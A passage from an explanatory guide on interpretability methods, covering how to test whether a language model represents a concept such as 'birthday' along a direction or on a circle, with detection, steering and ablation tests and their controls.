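5. Do the same in the rotated versions. Each time, rotate the activation, set its top ten coordinates to their averages, rotate it back and let the model continue.

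Each rotation needs its own ranking of coordinates, so that the best of the 768 original coordinates is compared with the best of the 768 rotated ones. Comparing it with one random direction would be unfair, because the best of many candidates will look good even if all of them are arbitrary.

The unrelated texts in step 4 guard against outliers. *BERT Busters* (2021) found that disabling a few outlier coordinates (less than 0.0001% of the parameters) severely disrupted BERT. Ablating an outlier that happened to rank highly for birthday could therefore damage the model's predictions about everything. Ablating ten low-ranked coordinates that vary about as much as the high-ranked ones would give another comparison.

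If the original coordinates detect birthdays better than the rotated ones, but ablating them does no more harm than ablating the rotated ones, the model may not use them or may have copies of the same information elsewhere. There is good reason to think a coordinate stands for "birthday" only if it detects birthdays better than the rotated coordinates do, ablating it harms predictions about birthdays more than ablating the rotated ones does, and unrelated predictions stay largely intact.

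GPT-2's layer-8 birthday feature would probably fail at the first comparison, because removing coordinates 288 and 132 from its direction would reduce its squared length by only about 3% and leave a vector with a cosine similarity of 0.985 with the original.

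## Concepts that need a plane or a curve

A direction gives each text a single number. That is enough to record whether a text involves a birthday, but a birthday also falls on a date, and dates repeat every year. If a model placed the months on a line from January to December, two neighbouring months would sit at opposite ends. A circle avoids this. With January at 0 degrees and each month 30 degrees after the last, month *m* (counting January as 0) has two coordinates:

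(cos 30m°, sin 30m°)

If the months are evenly spaced around a unit circle with January at 0 degrees, March is at 60 degrees, or (0.5, 0.87), and November is at 300 degrees, or (0.5, −0.87). The two months have the same first coordinate, and choosing a different axis only changes which months coincide or nearly coincide. A researcher looking for the month of a birthday therefore has to find a plane rather than a single direction.

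### Irreducible features

Any two directions span a plane, so there has to be a reason to treat a particular plane as one unit. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, call a multi-dimensional feature reducible if some rotation and shift splits its coordinates into two parts that meet either of these conditions:

- The parts are statistically independent, as latitude and longitude roughly are for place names.
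- The feature is a mixture, meaning that one part stays at zero on some share of the texts. A separate direction for each breed of dog is an example, because a text about a poodle leaves the other breeds' directions unused.

A two-dimensional feature is irreducible if no rotation and shift can make its two coordinates independent or place a large share of its points on a line. The months, arranged in a circle, are an example. If a month's first coordinate is 0.5, its second must be 0.87 or −0.87, so the coordinates are not independent. No straight line passes through more than two of the twelve months.

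Real activations never meet the conditions exactly, so Engels and colleagues replace them with two scores:

S = the smallest mutual information between the two coordinates, over all rotations

M = the largest share of points inside a narrow band around any straight line

Mutual information measures, in bits, how much knowing one coordinate reduces uncertainty about the other. The band extends on each side of the line by a tenth of the points' typical distance from it. An irreducible feature should have a high S and a low M. For the days of the week in GPT-2 small, S was 0.95 bits and M was 0.475. According to *Notes on Geometry Papers*, most GPT-2 features scored below 0.2 on S and above 0.4 on M, so the weekdays differ from them mainly on S.

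### Searching a dictionary for circles

Engels and colleagues looked for such planes without choosing a concept first, using the dictionary features of sparse autoencoders. Two features are enough to rebuild a circle, but both would have to be active at almost every point, which the training penalty discourages. In a toy test on points from a circle, the penalty term was 1.93 for a dictionary with two features and about 1.27 for one with ten, which spread its features around the circle. Neighbouring features on a circle point in similar directions, so a search can find them by clustering:

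1. Link every pair of dictionary features whose cosine similarity is above a threshold, and treat each connected group as a cluster.
2. Rebuild the activations from one cluster's features alone, skipping tokens on which none of them is active.
3. Apply PCA to the rebuilt activations, and project them onto components 1 and 2, then 2 and 3, 3 and 4, and 4 and 5.
4. Compute S and M in each of these planes and average them.

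In GPT-2, the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century each lay in order around a circle. Among 1,000 clusters ranked by S × (1 − M), the days came 9th, the years 15th and the months 28th. The circle was usually clearest in components 2 and 3. The first component measured how strongly the cluster was active, so the full shape is closer to a cone. The same search found circles for days and months in Mistral 7B, a larger open model.

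The ranking only helps to choose which clusters to inspect. Engels and colleagues had already picked out the three circles by eye, and they don't know whether the other high-scoring clusters represent something they failed to recognise.

### Why months form a circle

The circle can form even in a model that can't calculate with dates. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) found that how often two months appear near each other in text depends mainly on the interval between them. They proved that word vectors learned from such counts must form a closed loop, made of one large circle and smaller ripples that repeat two, three or more times a year. The loop appeared both in simple word vectors trained on Wikipedia and in a large language model.

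The circle of months remained even when the researchers removed every sentence in which two months occur together. They attribute this to the many other words whose frequency varies with the time of year, since a month's position can be recovered from the seasonal words that appear with it. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (Storan, Tolias and Miolane, 2026) extends the proof to other kinds of symmetry, including one among musical chords that produces the circle of fifths.

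A model can represent weekdays or months in a circle without using that circle for arithmetic. Engels and colleagues gave three models prompts such as "Two days from Monday is" and "Four months from January is". GPT-2 has these circles, but it answered 8 of 49 weekday questions and 10 of 144 month questions correctly, about as many as it would by guessing. Mistral 7B got 31 and 125 right, and Llama 3 8B got 29 and 143.

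### Moving a point around the circle

Engels and colleagues tested whether Mistral and Llama use their circles by moving the activation for "Monday" to another day's position. They reduced the activations to five principal components and fitted a linear map, which they call a circular probe, from these components to an ideal circle. They then placed the activation at the new day's point on the circle and set everything outside the circle's plane to its average over all prompts.

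In the early layers of both models, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation with one from a prompt about the new day. At layer 8 of Mistral, the new correct answer scored 2.58 higher than the old one on average, which corresponds to odds of about 13 to 1. The effect disappeared after layers 15 to 17, where the model copies the day to the end of the prompt.

The plane found by clustering dictionary features did slightly worse than the circular probe at layer 8, with a lead of 2.01, but carried over better to other layers. When applied two layers earlier, the plane gave a lead of 2.32, while the probe trained at layer 8 left the old and new answers about level. Engels and colleagues also moved the activation to points inside and outside the circle at 100 angles. Mistral's answer mostly depended on the angle, as it should if the angle represents the day.

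In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) show that the closely related Llama 3.1 8B does calendar arithmetic by ordinary addition, rather than by turning the point around the circle (two sevenths of the way to add two days). Asked for the month six months after August, it adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February. When they copied the relevant part of the activations from "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February". When they copied in the opposite direction, it tended to answer "14". Even for month questions that the model got wrong, such as twenty months after October, 63% of these transfers produced the correct sum.

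The circle represents the month, but the model doesn't calculate by rotating it. The timing is also consistent with this, because the answer emerges at layer 18, before a circle for it appears at the end of the prompt at layers 22 to 25. Just 28 neurons in layer 18 perform most of the addition, and disabling them reduced accuracy on ordinary sums from 95% to 24%. The earlier interventions are compatible with this conclusion, because moving the point changes which month the model starts from, however it then calculates the answer.

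### Testing a suspected plane

The same methods can test whether a model represents the month of a birthday in a plane.

1. Write about twenty sentences such as "Her birthday is in March, so we booked early", each in twelve versions that differ only in the month. Record the activation at the month's token, at one layer.
2. From each activation, subtract the average for the twelve versions of its sentence. This removes whatever the sentence adds to every month.
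3. Average the results for each month over half of the sentences, and apply PCA to the twelve averages. Look at several pairs of components, because the circle may not be in the first two.
4. Project the other half of the sentences onto the chosen plane, and check that the months follow the calendar around the centre.
5. Within the plane, subtract the average for the stated month and add the average for another. Then check whether the model's answer to a question such as "Which month comes after her birthday?" changes to match. Moves of the same size in random directions at right angles to the plane provide a comparison.

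The second step makes a large difference on natural text. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) used nearly 50,000 web excerpts ending in a weekday. Activations for the same day were scattered by 0.65 of the circle's radius, not far below the distance of 0.90 between neighbouring days. When they replaced the final word with each of the seven days and subtracted the average of the seven activations, the scatter fell to 0.23, because context had mostly shifted all seven days together.

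The correct order is strong evidence if nothing in the method favours it. Seven points can go around a circle in 360 different orders, and twelve in about 20 million, if we ignore the starting point and the direction of travel.

Finding the days of the week in order around a circle is much weaker evidence when the circle comes from a circular probe, because the probe is fitted to that order. The average embeddings of the seven days span only six dimensions once their common mean is removed, and a probe that can use five of them can put the days roughly on a circle in almost any order. Testing the probe on new sentences won't reveal this problem, since they contain the same seven days. To check for it, one can refit the probe with the days shuffled and see how much worse it does. The circles that Engels and colleagues found with PCA don't have this weakness, because PCA isn't given the calendar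 order.

### When a number lies on a curve

Quantities that don't repeat can also need more than one direction. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, predicts line breaks in fixed-width text. The model has to track how many characters the current line contains. A linear probe explained 98.5% of the variance in this count (R² = 0.985), but a score that high doesn't prove that the model uses a single direction.

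However, the average activations for counts from 1 to 150 formed a twisting curve, and six principal components were needed to capture 95% of their variance. A probe can do well on such a curve because it advances steadily along one direction while bending in the others. But moving an activation along the probe's direction would take it off the curve.

Gurnee and colleagues found that removing the six-dimensional space made the model's predictions much worse only where the next token was a line break. When, within these six dimensions, they replaced the average for the true count with the average for another count, the model broke the line in a different place. This may help explain why removing a single direction for token length from Pythia-70m had so little effect on its line breaks.

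One reason for the curve is that it makes different counts easier to tell apart. On a straight line from the origin with equal spacing, the vector for 150 would be 150 times as long as the vector for 1, and the model's normalisation would remove most of that difference. The curve also helps the model compare the count with the width of the line of text. Attention compares vectors by their dot product. If both numbers lay on a single straight line, the dot product would grow as either number grew. For two points on a circle of radius 1, the dot product is the cosine of the angle between them, which is highest when the points match. Some attention heads rotate one curve relative to the other so that the match occurs when the count is slightly below the width, just before the line of text is full.

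### Steering along the curve

If a concept lies on a curve, steering in a straight line moves the activation through points that ordinary text never produces. On the ideal circle of months, January is at (1, 0) and May is at (−0.5, 0.87). Halfway along the straight line between them is (0.25, 0.43), which points towards March but at half the usual length. Halfway from January to July is (0, 0), which doesn't point to any month.

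In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) compared steering Llama 3.1 8B along a straight line with steering it along a curve. They averaged the model's activations for each answer to simple questions about weekdays, months, letters and ages, and drew a smooth curve through the averages. They fitted a second curve to the model's normal output probabilities. Then they steered from one value to another in 50 steps, along either a straight line or the first curve, and measured how far the outputs strayed from the normal ones.

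| Task | Straight line | Along the curve | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.93 | 0.34 | 2.7 |
| Months | 1.09 | 0.36 | 3.0 |
| Letters | 6.95 | 2.42 | 2.9 |
| Ages | 13.49 | 5.21 | 2.6 |

On average, straight steering strayed 2.8 times as far as steering along the curve. Along the curve, the most likely answer moved through the values in order. With straight steering, it often jumped between values that aren't neighbours, and near the middle an unrelated token was sometimes more likely than any of the values. *Steering Along Manifolds to Control Neural Networks*, a short account of the work by the interpretability company Goodfire, gives the example of a path from Monday to Friday, where straight steering produces tokens that aren't days.

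Wurgaft and colleagues also searched for activations that would move the model's outputs along their normal curve. When the concept was months, the path of these activations matched the activation curve with an R² of 0.75, compared with 0.32 for a straight line. When the concept was age, the match was weaker, with an R² of 0.47 compared with 0.24 for a straight line.

The benefit of following a curve probably depends on how curved the concept's representation is. *Curveball Steering* (2026) reports that its own curved method works best where the curvature is high. These results give little reason to replace a straight line with a curve when making a model write about birthdays in general, since that task has no sequence of values to pass through.

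### Points between two days

A smooth curve through the averages for the seven days of the week also passes through points between them, which may not mean anything. Engels and colleagues found that in Mistral, "very early on Monday" shifts the activation towards Sunday and "very late on Monday" shifts it towards Tuesday, which suggests that the circle represents continuous time.

Gupta and colleagues found similar shifts in Llama 3.1 8B, but they were at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "notably dusty", caused shifts of about the same size. Steering the activation up to halfway towards the next day changed the hour the model predicted by less than 0.02 hours, or about a minute. Moving it equally far off the circle, along the difference between late and early times, changed the prediction by one to two hours. Expressing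 uncertainty, as in "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday", mostly moved the activation towards the centre of the circle instead of around it.

Gupta and colleagues also repeated the steering along a curve at layer 2 instead of layer 28. The output hardly changed near each day and changed quickly in between, even on the prompts that Wurgaft and colleagues had used. The transitions at layer 28 may therefore be smooth mostly because that layer is close to the output, where a small change in the activation translates fairly directly into a small change in the probabilities. Gupta and colleagues conclude that the model has seven separate states arranged in a circle. Part of the step pattern comes from the scores of the weekday names, and a concept without seven fixed names might behave differently.

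So a point three quarters of the way from March to April may not mean a birthday late in March. Some evidence suggests that models also represent individual dates. Gurnee and colleagues describe earlier findings that the dates of the year form a closed curve shaped like the seam of a baseball. *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that GPT-2 small seems to space the years of the twentieth century on a logarithmic scale, with recent years further apart.

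These results cover several things a text can say about a birthday, including its month, its weekday and the age someone reaches. The evidence for circles concerns months and days of the week. No study discussed here shows a plane or a circle for "birthday" itself.

### When random concepts give the same pattern

Some published geometric patterns would appear for almost any set of concepts. *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2024) reports that in Gemma 2B, the vector for a broad category such as animals is at right angles to the vector that separates a narrower category, such as mammals, from other animals. It also reports that sets of categories form polytopes, such as triangles and tetrahedra, with one category at each corner.

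*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* repeats the analysis with nonsense categories, one of which contained "toaster", "penguin", "jelly", "cactus" and "submarine". The same right angles and polytopes appeared, both with these categories and with an unembedding filled with random numbers. In an earlier version, *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models*, words for joy were at right angles to sadness, although one would expect them to point in opposite directions.

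The cause is partly a step called whitening, which rescales the token vectors to remove correlations between coordinates and give each the same variance. This pushes the vectors towards right angles with one another. Suppose it gives "toaster", "penguin" and "cactus" the vectors (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). The average of this meaningless category is (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), and "toaster" minus the average is (2/3, −1/3, −1/3). Their dot product is:

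2/9 − 1/9 − 1/9 = 0

The right angle appears even though the category is meaningless. Gemma 2B has far more tokens than its 2,048 coordinates, so whitening can't make all the token vectors exactly perpendicular. But two random vectors with that many coordinates are already nearly perpendicular, typically with a cosine of only 0.022. The polytopes are even weaker evidence, because any three points that don't lie on one line form a triangle. A reader of the critique also pointed out that the plotted mammal words had helped define the axes, so they would land in the expected corner anyway.

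Park and colleagues don't appear to have published a direct reply, but the slides for one of their talks compare the cosines between concepts with those for shuffled vectors, which is a suitable control for the right angles. A later paper, *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (Nava and Wyart, 2026), makes the more specific prediction that if words closer together in a hierarchy also occur together more often, the principal components should separate broad branches first and finer ones later. In both word2vec and Gemma 2B, one component separated plants from animals, and the next two separated birds from fish and flowers from trees. Nonsense categories have no such hierarchy. Nava and Wyart conclude that the hierarchical pattern is real but doesn't depend on exact right angles.

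The objection is weaker against the circles because their points must also fall in the right order. Twelve unrelated vectors of equal length, all at right angles to each other, would spread their variance evenly over eleven components, so any two components would hold about 18% of it. The vectors would also be very unlikely to fall in calendar order. The table gives a control for each kind of pattern.

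| Pattern | Why it can appear without meaning | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Concepts at right angles | Whitening and high dimension | Shuffled vectors and an untrained unembedding |
| Categories at the corners of a polytope | Almost any few points form one | Random word groups of the same size |
| Words on the expected side of an axis | The same words defined the axis | Words left out of the calculation |
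| Values in order around a circle | A probe fitted to that order | PCA without labels, and probes fitted to shuffled orders |

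## Testing a candidate direction

Each of these methods returns a direction even if the model doesn't represent birthdays along it. Tests on recorded activations can show whether they contain information about birthdays, and changing the activations while the model runs can show what the model does with that information. Researchers usually start with the tests on recorded activations because they take less compute.

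### Held-out texts and near misses

The simplest test is to measure the direction's AUROC on texts that weren't used to compute it, because a direction can separate the original texts even if it doesn't stand for any concept. Suppose the activations for 100 texts are pure noise, with equal variance in each of 4,096 coordinates, and someone labels half of the texts "birthday" at random. The difference of means will separate the two groups by about 13 standard deviations, because it fits chance differences between them. On new texts, the same direction will do no better than guessing.

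*AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared detection methods on 500 concepts at each of four layers, two in Gemma 2 2B and two in Gemma 2 9B. The concepts came from Neuronpedia's labels for dictionary features. For each concept, GPT-4o mini wrote 72 answers that included the concept, and Gemma wrote 72 ordinary answers. On new texts, the difference of means had an average AUROC of 0.942 and a linear probe had 0.940. The dictionary feature whose label supplied the concept averaged only 0.695. Using the feature that best separated the training texts instead raised the average to 0.917.

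A classifier that only counted words reached 0.914, so most of this performance didn't require a language model's activations. Writing style may also have helped, since GPT-4o mini wrote the training texts with the concept and Gemma wrote those without it. To make the test harder, Wu and colleagues added near misses, which were texts, also written by GPT-4o mini, that used a related word in an unrelated sense. For "birthday", a near miss could use "party" in a story about an election.

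A birthday direction should also be tested against other near misses, such as texts about weddings, birth certificates, retirement parties and the birthday paradox. Each kind should have its own score, because an overall score can hide a failure on one of them. Suppose a tenth of the comparison texts are about weddings, and the direction separates birthday texts from these no better than chance but from the rest perfectly. The overall AUROC is then 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95, even though the AUROC for weddings alone is 0.5.

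### Ordinary text and the rarity problem

Test sets usually contain about as many birthday texts as others, but in ordinary text birthdays are rare. The birthday feature in Gemma 2 9B is active on 0.049% of tokens, so suppose that 0.05% of tokens concern birthdays, or 500 in a million. A detector that catches 99% of these and wrongly fires on 1% of the rest produces:

495 correct alarms + 9,995 false alarms = 10,490 alarms

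Only 4.7% of the tokens the detector flags are birthday tokens. AUROC doesn't reveal this, because it measures how often a birthday token scores higher than a non-birthday token, which doesn't depend on how rare birthday tokens are. If the projections of both groups follow bell curves of equal width, this detector has an AUROC of 0.9995.

On the same bell curves, a stricter threshold that fires on only 0.005% of other tokens gives 50 false alarms and still catches about 78% of the birthday tokens, so 89% of the alarms are right. Real projections probably have more extreme values than a bell curve, because words for related concepts, such as weddings, also score high. Estimating the false-alarm rate therefore requires a large sample of ordinary text. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.005%, a test needs about 60,000 other tokens without a single false alarm.

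Wu and colleagues measured how a concept's rarity affects detection by adding 3,600 texts without the concept, so that about 1% of the texts contained it. The table gives F1 scores averaged over the four layers. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged texts that contain the concept) and recall (the share of texts containing the concept that the detector flags). A perfect detector scores 1.

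| Detector | F1 with the concept in half the texts | F1 with the concept in about 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.92 | 0.75 |
| Linear probe | 0.91 | 0.69 |
| Word counts | 0.89 | 0.53 |
| GPT-4o mini's rating of the text | 0.87 | 0.48 |
| Dictionary feature | 0.74 | 0.28 |

The difference of means barely beat word counts when the concept was common, but beat them by a wide margin when it was rare. This result is better evidence for the direction than the AUROC scores. GPT-4o mini's steep fall may come from its rating scale, since ratings of only 0, 1 or 2 leave little room to raise the threshold.

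The quickest way to check a birthday direction is to use it to flag texts in a large collection, then read 100 of the flagged texts, chosen at random. This estimates the share of flags that are correct. Estimating how many birthday texts the direction misses takes more work, because someone also has to read texts it didn't flag.

### Other collections

The highest-scoring texts from a single collection can give a false impression of what a direction means. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues examined the ten sentences from each of four collections that had the highest values on individual coordinates of BERT's final layer. For coordinate 221, the top Quora questions were about the meaning of songs, the top Wikipedia sentences began with a date and described an event, and the top sentences from novels had someone pulling an object out of a coat,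 pocket or briefcase. On average, a coordinate had 2.5 different patterns across the four collections.

Random directions looked as meaningful as coordinates. Two annotators both saw a pattern in the top sentences for 82% of random directions and 80% of coordinates, compared with 14% of randomly chosen sets of sentences. Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this partly to the layout of the space. Each collection of sentences occupies its own region, and neighbouring sentences resemble each other, so the sentences furthest along almost any direction tend to be alike. A birthday direction could pick out something different in each collection, such as parties in greeting cards, dates of birth in biographies and company anniversaries in the news.

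Some directions kept their meaning across collections. Bolukbasi and colleagues sorted the texts in each of four collections by their value on a coordinate, split them into five equal groups, and checked whether a word became steadily more or less common from one group to the next. It did in all four collections for 1.9% of coordinate-word pairs, far more than expected by chance. The same check can be used on a birthday direction, where the share of birthday texts should rise from each group to the next in every collection.

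### Random directions and shuffled labels

Every test needs a comparison with directions that have nothing to do with birthdays. A random vector is a weak comparison because it mostly points where activations hardly vary. The difference between the activations for two random web texts is a stronger one. The most informative comparison is a direction for weddings, computed in the same way from the same number of texts. If the wedding direction identifies texts about birthdays nearly as well, the "birthday" direction probably stands for celebrations in general.

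To check the whole procedure, the researcher shuffles the labels, recomputes the direction at every layer, picks the best layer as before and records its score. With 20 birthday texts and 20 others to score on, the best of 32 layers would average an AUROC of about 0.69 if the layers were independent, even though the labels are meaningless. A score of 0.75 from the real labels would then be weak evidence that the direction stands for "birthday". Choosing the layer on one set of texts and scoring it on another removes the upward bias from picking the best score.

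### Steering scores

Steering tests whether adding the direction makes the model write about birthdays. In AxBench, the steered model answers ten general instructions per concept. A language model scores each answer from 0 to 2, combining three ratings in the same way as Scherbakov and colleagues. Wu and colleagues tried 14 steering strengths, chose the one that scored best on five of the instructions, and reported its score on the other five.

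Directions that detected a concept well often steered the model poorly. The average steering score was 0.098 for the linear probe, 0.239 for the difference of means and 0.165 for the dictionary features, while telling the model to include the concept scored 0.894. Choosing dictionary features by how well they separated the training texts greatly improved detection but slightly lowered their steering score, to 0.157.

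Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, explain this by distinguishing features that respond to a concept in the input from features that promote it in the output. One feature in an early layer of Gemma responded to the word "primary". Adding a lot of it made the model repeat "school", as if it had just read "primary". A feature for hair in a later layer activated on tokens that had little to do with hair, but at a suitable strength it made the model write a coherent sentence about a girl's hair. To find features that promote a concept in the output, Arad and colleagues strengthen each feature while the model reads "In my experience," and check whether the feature's top words become likely.

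Selecting features with a high score on this test raised the steering score at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B from 0.293 to 0.546. The unselected features already scored higher than the 0.191 reported in AxBench, so selection explains only part of the improvement over that benchmark. Selection also appears to drop the concepts whose features fail the test, which would leave an easier set than the one used to evaluate the other methods.

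Training the vector for steering is another improvement. *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) introduces RePS, which trains a vector so that adding it makes the model favour answers with the concept, and removing its direction makes the model favour answers without it. The table compares these results for Gemma 2 9B and includes LoRA, a standard form of fine-tuning that changes the model's weights, for reference.

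| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| Single vector trained with RePS | 0.892 | 0.624 |
| LoRA | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Dictionary features selected for their effect on output | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| Difference of means | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| Dictionary features in the original benchmark | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| Linear probe | 0.108 | 0.099 |

Other methods now beat prompting on some parts of the benchmark. At layer 10 of the smaller model, Gemma 2 2B, the RePS vector scored 0.756 and prompting scored 0.698. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) reports a method that imitates a prompt's effect on the activations and beats prompting at layer 20 of both models.

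Better labels also help with steering. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) matched dictionary features to tags, such as "baseball", that users had given posts on the Stack Exchange forums. On several forums, the matched features steered about as well as LoRA, but less well than prompting. Dropping the requirement that a feature affect the output made only a modest difference. This suggests that a feature that reliably detects a concept can often steer too, at least in the two layers tested, one in the middle of the model and one late. The low scores in AxBench may therefore be partly due to Neuronpedia's labels.

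A direction with a low steering score may still detect birthdays well. A high score shows that the direction can influence the text, but the researcher still has to compare its effect with that of random vectors of the same length and that of putting "write about birthdays" in the prompt.

### Predicting when steering fails

An average score hides the prompts on which steering has no effect or the opposite of the intended effect. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* examines this for 36 behaviours in Llama 2 7B Chat. For each behaviour, it computes a difference-of-means vector from 250 questions, each paired with two opposite answers, and tests the vector on 500 other questions. Two measures of the training activations predicted which behaviours could be steered well.

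The first test measures how well the pairs agree, by taking the average cosine between each pair's difference and the overall difference of means. In an invented example, two birthday pairs have the differences (1, 0.2) and (1, −0.2), while another two have (1, 2) and (1, −2). The difference of means is (1, 0) in both cases, but the average cosine is 0.98 in the first and 0.45 in the second, where the direction describes neither pair well.

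The second measure is how far apart the two groups lie along the direction, relative to their spread:

d′ = |mean₁ − mean₀| / √((variance₁ + variance₀) / 2)

For behaviours with a higher average cosine or d′, steering had larger effects and backfired on fewer questions. Both measures are quick to compute before any steering. These results come from one model and from questions with two possible answers, so a low value for "birthday" would suggest, but not prove, that steering will fail.

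The same experiments compared seven kinds of training prompt, which gave noticeably different directions for the same behaviour. These directions steered about equally well, so successful steering can't show that a researcher has found the only direction for birthday.

### How strongly the model reacts to a small push

A more sensitive test measures how much a small push along the direction changes later activations. In a preliminary experiment on Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 1.7B, researchers rotated an early activation towards a candidate direction, keeping its length fixed, and measured how far the activation near the end of the model moved.

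The candidates included differences of means between English and Mandarin, Python and Haskell, and male and female, each computed from 30 matched prompts per side. These directions caused a strong reaction at much smaller angles than random directions did. Dictionary features mostly behaved like random directions, even when among the most active on the text. Measuring changes in the output probabilities instead showed the same pattern.

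The researchers suggest that the model suppresses small changes that resemble interference between concepts, but not changes along a real concept's direction. If so, the model should react at a smaller angle for a birthday direction than for a random one. This difference may be weaker for a birthday than for a switch from English to Mandarin, because the switch affects almost every word that follows, while a birthday affects only a few. A strong reaction would also not show whether the model relies on the direction when it reads ordinary text.

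### Readable but unused, and the reverse

Token length is easy to read from the direction in *Mech Interp Puzzle 2*, but removing or adding that direction hardly changed Pythia-70m's line breaks. Regression succeeds whenever some weighted sum of the coordinates tracks length, but later layers may use a different weighted sum.

Conversely, a direction can steer the model but play little part in its normal processing. When researchers used a dictionary feature to steer Llama 3.1 8B towards the Eiffel Tower, the best strength was about twice the highest value recorded for that feature on its training text, so the model was reacting to activations that ordinary text had not produced.

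The tests can give conflicting results, as in an invented model with three coordinates. Birthday texts have the activation (1, 1, 0) and other texts have (0, 0, 0). The score of " cake" is the sum of the second and third coordinates. The first coordinate distinguishes birthday texts from others but has no effect on the score. Changing the third would change the score, but it is always zero on ordinary text. The table shows how adding two units of a direction, or ablating it on a birthday text, affects the score.

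| Direction | Gap between birthday and other texts | After adding two units | After ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| First coordinate | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Second coordinate | 1 | +2 | −1 |
| Third coordinate | 0 | +2 | 0 |
| First and third mixed, (0.71, 0, 0.71) | 0.71 | +1.41 | −0.5 |

The model uses only the second coordinate on ordinary text. The first coordinate behaves like the token-length direction in Pythia. The third coordinate steers the model well, but ablating it has no effect because there is no component along it to remove.

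The mixed direction passes all three tests, although the model uses neither of its parts on ordinary text. Ablating it leaves the activation (0.5, 1, −0.5), and the score falls because of the −0.5 in the third coordinate, a value that ordinary text never produces. To catch this, the researcher can ablate only the part of the direction along which ordinary activations vary. Here that part is the first coordinate, and removing it has no effect. A difference of means can't include the third coordinate, because the two groups don't differ there, but a vector trained to steer could.

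### Ablation on ordinary text

Ablation gives the best evidence that the model uses a direction, provided it leaves the activations close to normal. Setting the projection to zero may make them abnormal, because other texts rarely have a projection of exactly zero. Setting the projection to its average on comparison texts is safer. If that average is 0.5, the activation (2, 1) from the first example becomes (1.1, −0.2) instead of (0.8, −0.6).

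The birthday should affect the next word in the test sentences, as in "It's her birthday tomorrow, so I'm baking a", because average performance on web text would hide the effect. Prediction error is usually the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token. If birthday tokens were 0.05% of the text and ablation raised this error by 2 on each of them, which is a large increase, the average over all tokens would rise by only 0.0005 × 2 = 0.001.

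Ablating the wedding direction, and directions computed from differences between random web texts, gives a baseline for the damage ablation causes. If the birthday direction matters, ablating it should harm predictions about birthdays more than these other ablations do. It should also harm predictions about weddings or tax forms much less than predictions about birthdays.

If ablating a direction has no effect, the model may still have the information elsewhere. A new probe trained on the ablated activations can test for this. If it still detects birthdays in held-out texts, the ablation removed only part of the information. The effect also depends on the layer and the task, as the J-lens experiments showed, so one ablation with no effect is weak evidence that the model doesn't use the direction.

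### Side effects on related concepts

Steering towards birthdays may also make the model mention weddings, give people different ages or write worse answers. For every steering method in AxBench, the model followed instructions less well as steering strength increased. Jørgensen and Hansen describe feature steering as controlled damage to the model. A fair comparison of two directions therefore uses strengths that produce the same amount of birthday content. Otherwise, the direction with the weaker effect will appear to have fewer side effects.

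The most useful measurement is a small cross-test, in which the researcher steers with the birthday direction and counts mentions of both birthdays and weddings, then does the same with the wedding direction. If both directions raise both counts equally, neither is specific to its concept. Some spillover is reasonable, because both occasions involve parties, presents and cake. The researcher can also ask neutral questions about history or arithmetic to check whether the steering damages unrelated abilities.

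Side effects may also depend on the prompt. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) presents tests that cover 500 concepts in two Gemma 2 models and vary each method's strength. The tests include prompts in other languages, which would show whether a direction computed from English birthday texts still works when the user writes in Spanish.

### The evidence each claim needs

The table lists claims about a "birthday direction" and the minimum evidence needed to support each one. The evidence should come from the same model, layer and kind of text that the claim is about.

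| Claim | Least evidence needed |
|---|---|
| The activations contain information about birthdays | A high AUROC on held-out texts, well above the score with shuffled labels |
| The direction distinguishes birthdays from related things | A separate score for weddings, births, parties and other senses of the word |
| It can find birthdays in ordinary text | The share of alarms that are right at the natural frequency of birthdays, and an estimate of how many it misses |
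| It means the same thing in different kinds of text | Similar results in several collections, across the whole range of projections |
| It can make the model write about birthdays | More birthday content than random directions of equal length produce, in answers that stay fluent, with the share of prompts on which it fails |
| The model uses it | Ablation on ordinary birthday texts that harms predictions about birthdays more than control ablations do, with activations that stay close to normal |
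| It affects only birthdays | Little change in weddings, ages and unrelated answers under both steering and ablation |
| It is the model's only birthday direction | All the evidence for use, and no new probe that can still detect birthdays after ablation |
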